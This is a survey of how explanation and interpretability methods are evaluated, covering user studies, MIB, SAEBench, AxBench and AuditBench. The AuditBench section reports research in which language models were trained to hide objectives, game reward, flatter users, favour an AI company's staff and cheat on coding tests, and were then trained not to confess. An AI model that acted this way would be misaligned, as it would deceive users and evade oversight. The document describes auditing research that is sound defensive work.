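A few research groups have tested many kinds of explanation on the same task. One of the broadest comparisons is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction* (2022), by Silva, Schrum and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They recruited 286 people online and randomly assigned each to one of eight groups. Participants read short paragraphs about an imaginary person and answered multiple-choice questions about that person's likely preferences or actions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question.

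Seven of the groups also got an explanation of the suggestion, each of a different kind. For example, one group saw a decision tree, another saw three similar scenarios with their answers, and another read a counterfactual. The counterfactual described how the scenario would have to change for the agent's second choice to become the answer. The eighth group got no explanation. In the main part of the study, the agent was wrong on five of the 14 questions, and on those the explanation supported the wrong answer. Every group had the same questions and suggestions in the same order, so the differences that make separate studies hard to compare were mostly absent.

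Participants rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire. Counterfactuals got the highest average total, 177, followed by similar scenarios with 172. The group without explanations averaged 158, and the group that saw a table of probabilities for each answer averaged 145. Probabilities scored significantly lower than all six other kinds of explanation, and only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation.

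The groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice. An evaluator who had collected only ratings would have concluded that counterfactuals were better and missed the lack of a significant difference on these other measures.

This does not show that the explanations were equally useful. Each group had about 36 people. If they answered about 70% of the 14 questions correctly, a study this size would probably miss a difference of less than about eight percentage points between two groups. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves to make each kind high quality, so the results apply to forms of explanation at their best, and a method that has to generate counterfactuals from a real model might do worse. The questions needed only common sense, so people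 could often answer them without the agent's help.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on real models. LIME showed weights for up to five features. Anchor gave a rule that holds for inputs similar to the one explained. Decision Boundary listed step-by-step edits that would change the prediction, and Prototype showed the most similar typical case. Composite combined all four. They used two datasets for each method: film review sentences, which a model classified as positive or negative, and census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

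The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and some of them took the test again with a different method and dataset. In one kind of test, they studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the new cases again. In the other kind, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

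Hase and Bansal took care to avoid some faults of earlier studies. In some of those studies, people had to predict the model's output for the same case that the explanation was about. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so participants could read off the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and participants could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

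| Method | Gain on census records | Gain on film reviews | Rating on census records (1–7) | Rating on film reviews (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.25 points | 0.99 | 5.36 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | 5.01 | 1.71 | 4.99 | 3.86 |
| Decision Boundary | 5.27 | −1.93 | 4.61 | 3.85 |
| Prototype | 1.68 | 3.68 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| Composite | 0.33 | 3.80 | 5.10 | 4.47 |

The gains combine both kinds of test and come from 2,166 responses. LIME came first on the census records and fourth on the film reviews, while Composite went from last to first. This looks like the reversal in the invented example, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm it. Their 95% confidence intervals extend between 8.6 and 13.3 points on either side, and only LIME's gain on the census records was statistically significant. Even the difference between LIME's two gains could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs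 from about −3 to 23 points if the two estimates are independent.

Separating the results by kind of test gives one more significant gain. Prototype improved predictions about altered cases by 9.53 points, but its estimated effect in the other test was −2.64 points. Since the researchers made ten comparisons by dataset and another ten by kind of test, one significant result in each set is not strong evidence.

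Even with shared data, Prototype's users had to predict the outputs of a different network from the one LIME's users saw, because Prototype is a model as well as an explanation method. On the census records, Prototype's network was 81.90% accurate and the other was 83.49% accurate. The gap is small, and requiring the same model would have removed it but excluded Prototype.

Participants may also have improved through practice, because they studied the examples and predicted the same cases twice. *CoAX* (2026), a study with 335 participants, controls for this with a separate group that never sees explanations. But practice should raise the scores of all five methods by about the same amount, so it could make each method look more helpful than it is without changing their order. This is another reason to compare methods within one study.

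Instead of sharing a problem, each team could keep its own and also test LIME on it, and the evaluator could compare the teams' margins over LIME. This would work only if LIME helped about equally on every problem. Hase and Bansal's estimates suggest that it helps by 11 points on one problem and one point on another, so a team could get a large margin by choosing a problem on which LIME does badly.

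Bin Rawshan and colleagues' comparison of rules and weights provides better evidence of a reversal. They collected 27,600 trials from 340 people. One task concerned wine quality and the other whether mushrooms are edible, and each item in both tasks had six attributes. The researchers trained the same simple type of neural network for each task and explained it with either a linear model or a decision tree.

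Weights helped most with the wine, and rules helped most with the mushrooms. This makes sense because the wine's attributes have a roughly linear relationship with its quality, which a set of weights can express. The mushroom data are less linear, but a decision tree can handle that. The study doesn't prove that linearity was the cause, though, because the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the network was 85.0% accurate on the wine and 78.2% on the mushrooms.

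This suggests why earlier studies contradicted one another. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which rules helped people predict outputs with less effort, and another in which LIME's weights were more helpful than rules. Both findings may be correct for the data used. Researchers with only the wine task would have chosen weights and missed the exception.

### One task, several scores

Even with a shared problem, it can be unclear which method is better if the evaluator hasn't decided how to score them. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a method that attributes a model's output to distinct shapes in a picture. In its 976 trials, 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation marked as important and had to name the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with GradCAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, but they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials, far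 more often than GradCAM.

The two-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and the preference result comes from the inventors of the winning method. A more serious problem with the guessing task is that an explanation can score well by leaving the whole object visible, even if the model used only part of it. Neither score measures whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

The wording of a rating question can change how explanation methods rank. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had language models rate explanations on eight qualities. Methods that explain single predictions, such as LIME, scored higher on clarity, suitability for the task and how far a user could act on them. Methods that describe a model's overall behaviour scored higher on transparency, faithfulness to the model and help in judging how far to trust it. Language models may not rate explanations as people would, so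 these ratings are stronger evidence about the questions than about the methods. But a team that could choose the question after seeing the ratings could usually find one that favoured its own method.

People can also disagree when they all answer the same question. In *System Explanations*, Voorhees (2021) reports a pilot study with textual entailment systems, which decide whether one text follows from another. For instance, "a vehicle left the depot" follows from "two trucks left the depot". The systems justified their decisions, and six judges, standing in for end users, rated how comprehensible each justification was on a scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good".

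Agreement among the judges was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the justifications got at least one rating on the poor side and one on the good side. For 32 justifications, the six judges used all five possible ratings. A system's score could still depend heavily on who judged it, even though everything that a shared problem is supposed to hold constant was constant here.

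Using more judges can help. If r is the agreement between single judges, the reliability of the average of k judges is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.4 and six judges, this comes to 0.8, which is often good enough to compare systems. But the formula treats disagreement as random error. If three judges want a one-line reason and the other three want every step, the average describes neither group, and adding more judges of both kinds will make the evaluator more confident in that average. Voorhees concludes that there are no general answers to what an explanation should contain or how a system should present it.

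Ratings are also a doubtful substitute for measuring performance. On Hase and Bansal's census records, Composite got the second-highest rating but produced the smallest gain. When Hase and Bansal looked at individual answers, they found no evidence that participants who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the altered case correctly. Silva and colleagues found a positive correlation of only 0.15 between people's ratings and the number of questions they answered correctly.

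That leaves users' decisions, which have right answers but vary so much that the evaluator needs many people. If each person makes 20 predictions and gets about 70% right, the evaluator would need about 180 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented three-point gap between methods A and B on problem 1, even if everyone were equally good at the task. Testing DARPA's eleven teams on two shared problems would then take almost 4,000 people.

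## Problems whose right explanation is known in advance

An evaluator with a list of correct explanations could score each team's output against it without needing thousands of participants. But the list would have to record what the model relied on, and usually nobody knows that. If a heat map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the model may have relied on the snow, or the heat map may be wrong.

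One way around this is to fix the answer beforehand, in four steps:

1. Build data or a model in which a factor chosen by the evaluator decides the output.
2. Check that the trained model really uses that factor.
3. Run each explanation method on the model.
4. Score how much of the planted factor each explanation recovers.

The second step is easy to skip, and a test without it can rank methods in the wrong order.

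### Planting a cue

Suppose an evaluator builds a training set of truck clips and prints a small date stamp in the corner of nearly every clip that shows loading and almost no other clips. Two teams use these clips to train classifiers A and B. To find out what the classifiers learned, the evaluator tests both on new clips that show no loading, once with the stamp and once without. Adding the stamp raises the share of clips labelled "loading" from 6% to 88% for A, and from 6% to 7% for B. B's software shrinks every frame first, so the stamp becomes a few grey pixels, and B learned to recognise the activity around the trucks instead.

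The evaluator then scores two heat maps by their pixel overlap with the stamp. One comes from a method that accurately shows what a classifier used. The other comes from an edge detector, which does not use the classifier.

| Overlap with the stamp (invented) | Classifier A, uses the stamp | Classifier B, ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate heat map | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Edge detector | 0.10 | 0.10 |

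The accurate method wins easily on classifier A, but on classifier B it highlights the trucks and scores zero, losing to a program that has no access to the model.

The stamp predicts loading in the data, whichever classifier is being explained, but only classifier A relies on it. Explanation methods are supposed to describe the model, so an evaluator who knows only that the stamp is predictive in the data can't tell a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that learned something else.

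Even classifier A may rely on the trucks as well as the stamp, and then an accurate heat map of a stamped loading clip would highlight both and lose points for the trucks. Scoring only stamped clips without loading reduces this problem. Any bright patch in the corner might also change the classifier's output, so the evaluator should try a blank patch of the same size. The check shows only that the output depends on the stamp, not what happens inside the network, so it can't be used to score an explanation that names particular neurons. For that, the evaluator has to change the network's internal values or build the network to a known design.

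The early benchmarks of this kind used pictures and tables. CLEVR-XAI pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them, and scores heat maps by how much they concentrate on the objects relevant to the question. This standard is based on the scene and the question, so an accurate heat map would score badly if the model reached the correct answer in some other way. XAI-Bench generates tabular data from known distributions, which lets an evaluator calculate correct feature scores for a trained model, but it can only grade methods that give each feature a number. FunnyBirds consists of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The evaluator can delete a part and measure how the model's output changes, so the standard is based on the model's behavior. FunnyBirds accepts both heat maps and prototypes if someone converts them into a score for each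 part. Written explanations would be hard to evaluate with any of the three benchmarks.

### Locating a computation in a language model

More recent benchmarks deal with the internal workings of language models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's output by identifying the computations the model performs on these numbers. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four main tasks: working out who received an object in a sentence, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

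The first half of the benchmark concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that is responsible for a task. Take the sentence "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a pear to", which should continue with "Anna". The evaluator also prepares an altered sentence with a different answer, runs the network on both, and overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit with the values from the altered sentence. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the network should still answer "Anna". The score is

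faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to the other. N is the intact network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything overwritten. A circuit that behaves just like the full network gets 1, and one that recovers none of the network's preference gets 0. Since a method could score well by including most of the network, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. They call this area the circuit-model distance, and its best possible value is 0.

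None of this requires knowing the right circuit, but for one test Mueller and colleagues trained a network to do the names task through a circuit they had specified. They could then check whether each method scored connections in the circuit higher than the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random connection in the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

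| Method | How it scores a connection | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Overwrites each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Approximates exact patching from gradients, in steps between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | The same, in steps between two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
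| UGS | Learns which connections can go | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | Compares components' outputs and inputs, without overwriting anything | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

All the distances in the table are for the names task. Over all the tasks, EAP-IG-inputs did best on average, and random circuits, the trivial baseline in this half of the benchmark, did far worse than most methods. But the rankings in the last column don't match those in the other two very well. Exact patching found the best circuit in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the network whose circuit was known. Information flow routes tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but came far behind it on the ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because overwriting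 connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. One artificial network with one circuit is weak evidence about the methods, but clearly neither kind of test can replace the other.

The second half of the benchmark is about variables, the intermediate results that a model might calculate on its way to an answer. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, carries a one, and gets 42. Suppose a method identifies a place in the model as where the carried one is stored. The evaluator replaces the activations there with those from another sum, 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If the carried one is stored there, the model should now answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

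Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best in most of these comparisons. It uses examples with the expected answers to learn which directions in the activations to swap. Another approach swaps individual neurons and learns only which ones to include. The same selection procedure works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations in terms of a large dictionary of learned patterns. On the colour questions, with Gemma 2, swaps of the correct answer's position succeeded 77% of the time with DAS, 63% with neurons and 51% with sparse autoencoder features, averaged over layers. Neurons averaged higher than sparse autoencoder features in all 16 comparisons that Mueller and colleagues report, sometimes by only a point. They acknowledge that DAS had an advantage, because it is trained to maximise the measure on which they score it, and they treat its result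 as a ceiling for methods that learn their features without such help.

Almost every method failed on the carried one. All of them scored at about chance on Gemma 2, and even DAS averaged only 54% on Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may store the variable in a form that these methods can't pick out, or may not carry ones at all. Classifier B raised the same problem. People are known to carry ones when they add, but nobody had established that the models do. A failed swap is therefore not evidence against the method, although a successful one is evidence both that the variable exists and that the method found it.

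*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which outside teams later tried to improve on these results. Combining several circuit methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. For variables, the big improvements came from methods that can learn nonlinear relationships. These gains are harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible method trained on the expected answers might learn to produce the right swaps without finding anything the model itself uses.

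### Testing the measures for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular because they need no labelled examples. They learn to rebuild the activations x from a small number of active features z, usually by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on active features)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training discourages active features. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as baseball. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, mostly on a small version of Gemma 2. Only sparse autoencoders can enter, so the benchmark is much narrower than MIB.

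Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has correct labels for a language model's internal features. They use eight measures instead, several of which rely on labelled text. In sparse probing, an evaluator tries to predict a person's profession from their biography using only one or a few features. In spurious correlation removal, the evaluator starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, switches off the features most associated with gender, and measures how much better the classifier recognises professions. The labels describe the biographies, so the evaluator has to assume that a good set of features would correspond to them.

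The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, although it was worse than several rivals at reconstructing activations. A researcher who judged it only by reconstruction, the usual measure, would have rejected it. Every sparse autoencoder was better for probing than the same number of raw activations, but simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover more uses.

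*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses problems with known answers to test SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin had helped to build. He wanted to know whether better sparse autoencoders score higher on its measures. He trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, each a combination of a few of 16,384 known patterns. Because he knew the true patterns, he could calculate how well each autoencoder had recovered them. He also constructed a perfect autoencoder directly from the true patterns.

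Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect sparse autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off ten features, its scores correlated at 0.65 with the true quality of the trained autoencoders. With 500 features, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. On a real language model, when the two measures switched off many features, sparse autoencoders scored lower as they were trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

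Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks that the sparse autoencoders should be able to handle. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. But most measures could not reliably distinguish between similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each, and on several measures the best variant was different for each starting point.

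These results weaken the case for the Matryoshka design but do not overturn it. The design led on five measures, including the two that Chanin rejects. A third, sparse probing, passed his test, but Karvonen and colleagues had found only small differences between designs on it. Chanin did not check the other two in the same way. RAVEL, which tests whether someone can change one fact about a city without changing others, needs a real language model, and he left out feature absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault.

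### Simple baselines on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) allow a much wider range of methods. They had a language model write passages containing each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They added difficult counterexamples that use a related word in a different sense. A method has to detect whether a passage contains the concept and steer Gemma 2 to include the concept in its answers to unrelated requests.

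A language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the request gets zero.

The simplest of the methods for reading the model's activations is difference in means. It subtracts the average activations for passages without the concept from the average for passages with it:

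w = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

The result is a direction, w. The method detects the concept by measuring how far a new passage's activations h point along w, and it steers the model by adding a multiple of w to h.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
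| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Simple baselines did best on both tasks. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection, and a written instruction to include the concept was the best way to steer. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, learns detection and steering together and was the only method for editing activations that came close to the alternatives. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, ranked second for detection but close to the bottom for steering, so how well a method recognises a concept in a model's activations is a poor guide to how well it can control that concept.

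A method that counts the words in the passage scores 0.914 on the detection task without using Gemma 2, which shows how little the task has to do with explaining a model. The known answer, that the passage mentions the bridge, is a fact about the text. Steering does test an effect on the model, but prompting wins without explaining anything. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also points out that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. AxBench is good evidence about which method to use for finding or inserting a concept, but weaker evidence about which method gives the best account of the model.

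Using labelled examples to select the feature raised the sparse autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, with no change to the autoencoders themselves. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain part of the low scores. But selecting features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve steering with better labels. They compared the texts that activated each feature with the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. These features steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

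This shows that some features steer well, which the original benchmark had obscured. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder will have a good feature for the concept a user wants, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that matched a feature best. Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from the list of existing feature labels, good and bad. To compare the two results fairly, an evaluator would need to choose the concepts before anyone looked for features.

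### Finding a hidden behaviour

In AxBench, the teams know which concept to look for. An evaluator can instead keep the planted answer secret and have investigators find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to game its reward, the score used in training, and then to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told the answer found the objective. But human teams are scarce, and they can't take the test again once they know the answer.

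AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of the single model. It trains copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Examples include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, an AI company. It plants each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that show it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. It then uses two further kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

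They also ran the check that classifier B would have failed. For every model, they generated 50 situations designed to bring out the behaviour and had a language model grade the responses. All the trained models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This establishes a fact about each model, which most of the labelled text in SAEBench or AxBench cannot do.

In AuditBench, the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can chat with the model under investigation and use one additional tool. It ends by listing ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. AuditBench can test very different kinds of tools because the answer is a plain statement about how the model behaves. One tool might list sparse autoencoder features and another might return transcripts of conversations, and the investigator has to interpret the output. In MIB,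 by contrast, a method has to point to a place inside the network. AuditBench therefore fixes what the user must find out but leaves the form of explanation open, although its user is a language model and not a person.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
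| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, a program that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the investigator gets text out of the model. Text completion has the model continue a raw document, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied inputs. Without that second model, the investigator did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

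Tools that read or change the model's activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For example, on one version of a model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs without a tool, in eight with sparse autoencoder features, and in 15 each with prefilling and with text completion with a helper.

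The absolute success rates are hard to interpret, because an investigator with ten guesses could get some of the behaviours right by listing common faults such as flattery. The differences between tools are more informative. The known answer is true but incomplete, because Llama had quirks before the researchers planted anything, and an investigator that correctly reports one of these gets no credit.

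The investigator's own limitations affect the ranking too. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator tried generic puzzles and missed the cheating, so the explanation got no credit for a useful clue. A stronger investigator might have followed it up, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of these differences to shrink as investigators improve. They also tested the tools' output directly during development, but tools that did well there did not always help the investigator.

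### Planted and natural behaviours

Auditors of real systems look for behaviour that nobody put there on purpose, and planted behaviour might be easier to find. It might also leave traces of how it was planted, and a tool that detects only those traces would do well on the benchmark but be useless elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. In some models trained on invented documents, simple techniques were enough to reveal what the documents were about.

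Some of the successes in AuditBench seem to depend on how the behaviour was planted. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Text completion has a model produce documents, so it may be drawing out the material used to plant the behaviour. User sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, exposed the model that favours Anthropic's staff because it invented users who said they worked there, like those in its training conversations. A model that had developed the same favouritism by accident might have no such conversations to reproduce.

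The main defence against this in AuditBench is variety. If a tool works only on behaviours planted in one way, testing it on models made in another way should reveal that. The results show why this was necessary:

| How the researchers made the models | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented documents, weaker training against confession | 51.3% average success across tools |
| Sample conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% average success across tools |

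On the harder group of models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better. An evaluator who tested only on the easier models would have recommended tools that made little difference or did harm on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of model with a planted problem is most like a future system with a real one, and that developers should test their tools on many kinds.

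Variety doesn't fully answer the objection, since all 56 models acquired their behaviour through deliberate, narrow training. The drop from the easy models to the hard ones is evidence that results may not transfer to natural behaviour, but it can't show how large the loss would be or which tools would be most affected. The main results also come from a single base model.

Chanin had a similar difficulty with artificial activations. When he varied the design of the artificial model within reasonable limits, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal measure and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. An evaluator who had tried only the most favourable design would have considered the measure excellent. Chanin cautions that even a measure that passes his tests might not be correct for real language models.

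An evaluator could test tools on more natural behaviour by using quirks that Llama already had. If an investigator reports one, the evaluator can test for it in new conversations, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for the planted behaviours, and add confirmed quirks to the next round with a fresh investigator. Nobody would have planted these quirks, so no tool could succeed by recovering training material written to plant them. The collection would still favour the tools that found the quirks, and it would omit any behaviour that every tool missed.

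## How hard the problem must be

A test problem has to include cases that users would decide wrongly without an explanation and in which an explanation could reveal the mistake. If users already decide correctly on their own, an evaluator may learn nothing about the explanations, even with a sensible choice of decision and a fair score.

### Counting the room

Suppose software labels 100 clips as "loading" or "not loading", and an analyst accepts or rejects each label. If the software is right on 90 clips, an analyst who accepts every label scores 90, and explanations can raise that score by at most 10 points. If the software is right on 98, explanations can add at most 2 points.

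Real analysts don't accept every label. An analyst who catches four of the ten wrong labels but rejects five of the 90 correct ones scores 89. That leaves room to improve by 11 points, six from wrong labels the analyst accepted and five from correct labels the analyst rejected. The evaluator can't calculate this room for improvement from the software's accuracy alone, and has to measure how well users do when they see its answers without explanations.

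Some of the remaining mistakes may be beyond any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* handles this by comparing users with an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how often each kind of evidence goes with each outcome:

room = R(case) − R(users' decisions)

R is the average score of an ideal decision-maker, who sees everything in the case in the first term and only what users decided without an explanation in the second. An explanation computed from the input and the model's output cannot raise the first term, because an ideal decision-maker would already have extracted whatever it contains. It can only help people use the evidence they already have. In FICO's contest, for example, the best models were right about 74% of the time, but much of the remaining error may depend on things that a credit record doesn't contain, such as who will lose a job next year.

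Small gains are also expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgements. A rise from 90% to 95% takes about 430 per group, and a rise from 98% to 99% about 2,300. Both explanations halve the number of errors, but the second needs more than five times as much data. The true cost is usually higher, because 20 judgements by one person are not independent, and neither are 50 people's judgements of the same clip.

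### Hard for the user or hard for the system

A problem can be hard for the software and still leave almost no room for explanations to help. If the software mislabels 30 clips in 100 but its mistakes are obvious, such as calling an empty car park "loading", the analyst will catch them without an explanation. Software that mislabels only ten clips leaves more room for explanations to help if the analyst would otherwise miss eight of those mistakes.

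In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues varied how hard the task was for the user while keeping the AI's error rate constant. They asked 340 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, whatever the size of the maze. Half the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

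The highlighted paths made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. Someone can check a suggestion for a 10-by-10 maze about as quickly by solving the maze as by following the highlighted path.

These explanations were unusually good because the researchers made sure that each wrong path contained a visible flaw. A heat map of a real classifier may show no visible flaw when the classifier is wrong. In further experiments, explanations reduced mistaken acceptance more when they took less effort to check. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers. A test with poorly paid volunteers may therefore overstate how much explanations could reduce mistaken acceptance in a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

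### DARPA's lessons from 2021

As DARPA's programme was ending in July 2021, its manager, Matt Turek, presented lessons from user studies with 12,700 participants in total. One was that explanations improve users' performance only if the task is difficult enough for an explanation to help. Another was that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

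The first lesson is nearly true by definition, since nobody can improve on a decision that is already right. The second would follow if users normally accepted the AI's answers, because then only its mistakes would leave room for improvement. But users who distrust a good system may gain more from explanations of its correct answers.

The lessons are bullet points on a slide, without effect sizes or a cited study for each one. Turek cites a 2019 report on the programme's first phase, when the teams still picked their own problems, so the 12,700 people were not all in one comparable experiment. The slides are good evidence of what DARPA concluded, but an evaluator can't use them to decide how difficult a task should be.

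### When more room did not help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six feature attribution methods on three pairs of image classes. The first pair was wolves and huskies, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The second was two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the third was kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

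About 240 people took part in each experiment. Each person saw heat maps from one method, a fake heat map that did not depend on the classifier, or no explanation. They studied five examples in each of three sessions. After each session, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without explanations.

| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without explanations, last session | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
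| Correct predictions with the best method, last session | 84.1% | 86.3% | 62.6% |
| Methods significantly better than no explanation, all sessions | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The fox dataset left the most errors to correct, yet no method helped. With about 30 people per method, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but over all three sessions combined, none of the six groups given explanations scored above the group without them. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. A user who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know which shape of ear means "kit fox". They found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Three datasets are too few to establish the cause, but the result shows that an evaluator can't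 choose a problem by its difficulty alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tries a different way to leave room for improvement. In the earlier experiments it reviews, the AI was usually more accurate than people working either alone or with its help. On one set of deceptive hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept all of the AI's answers will raise their score on such a problem.

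Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to classify 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and to answer 20 logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each group of about 100 people saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation.

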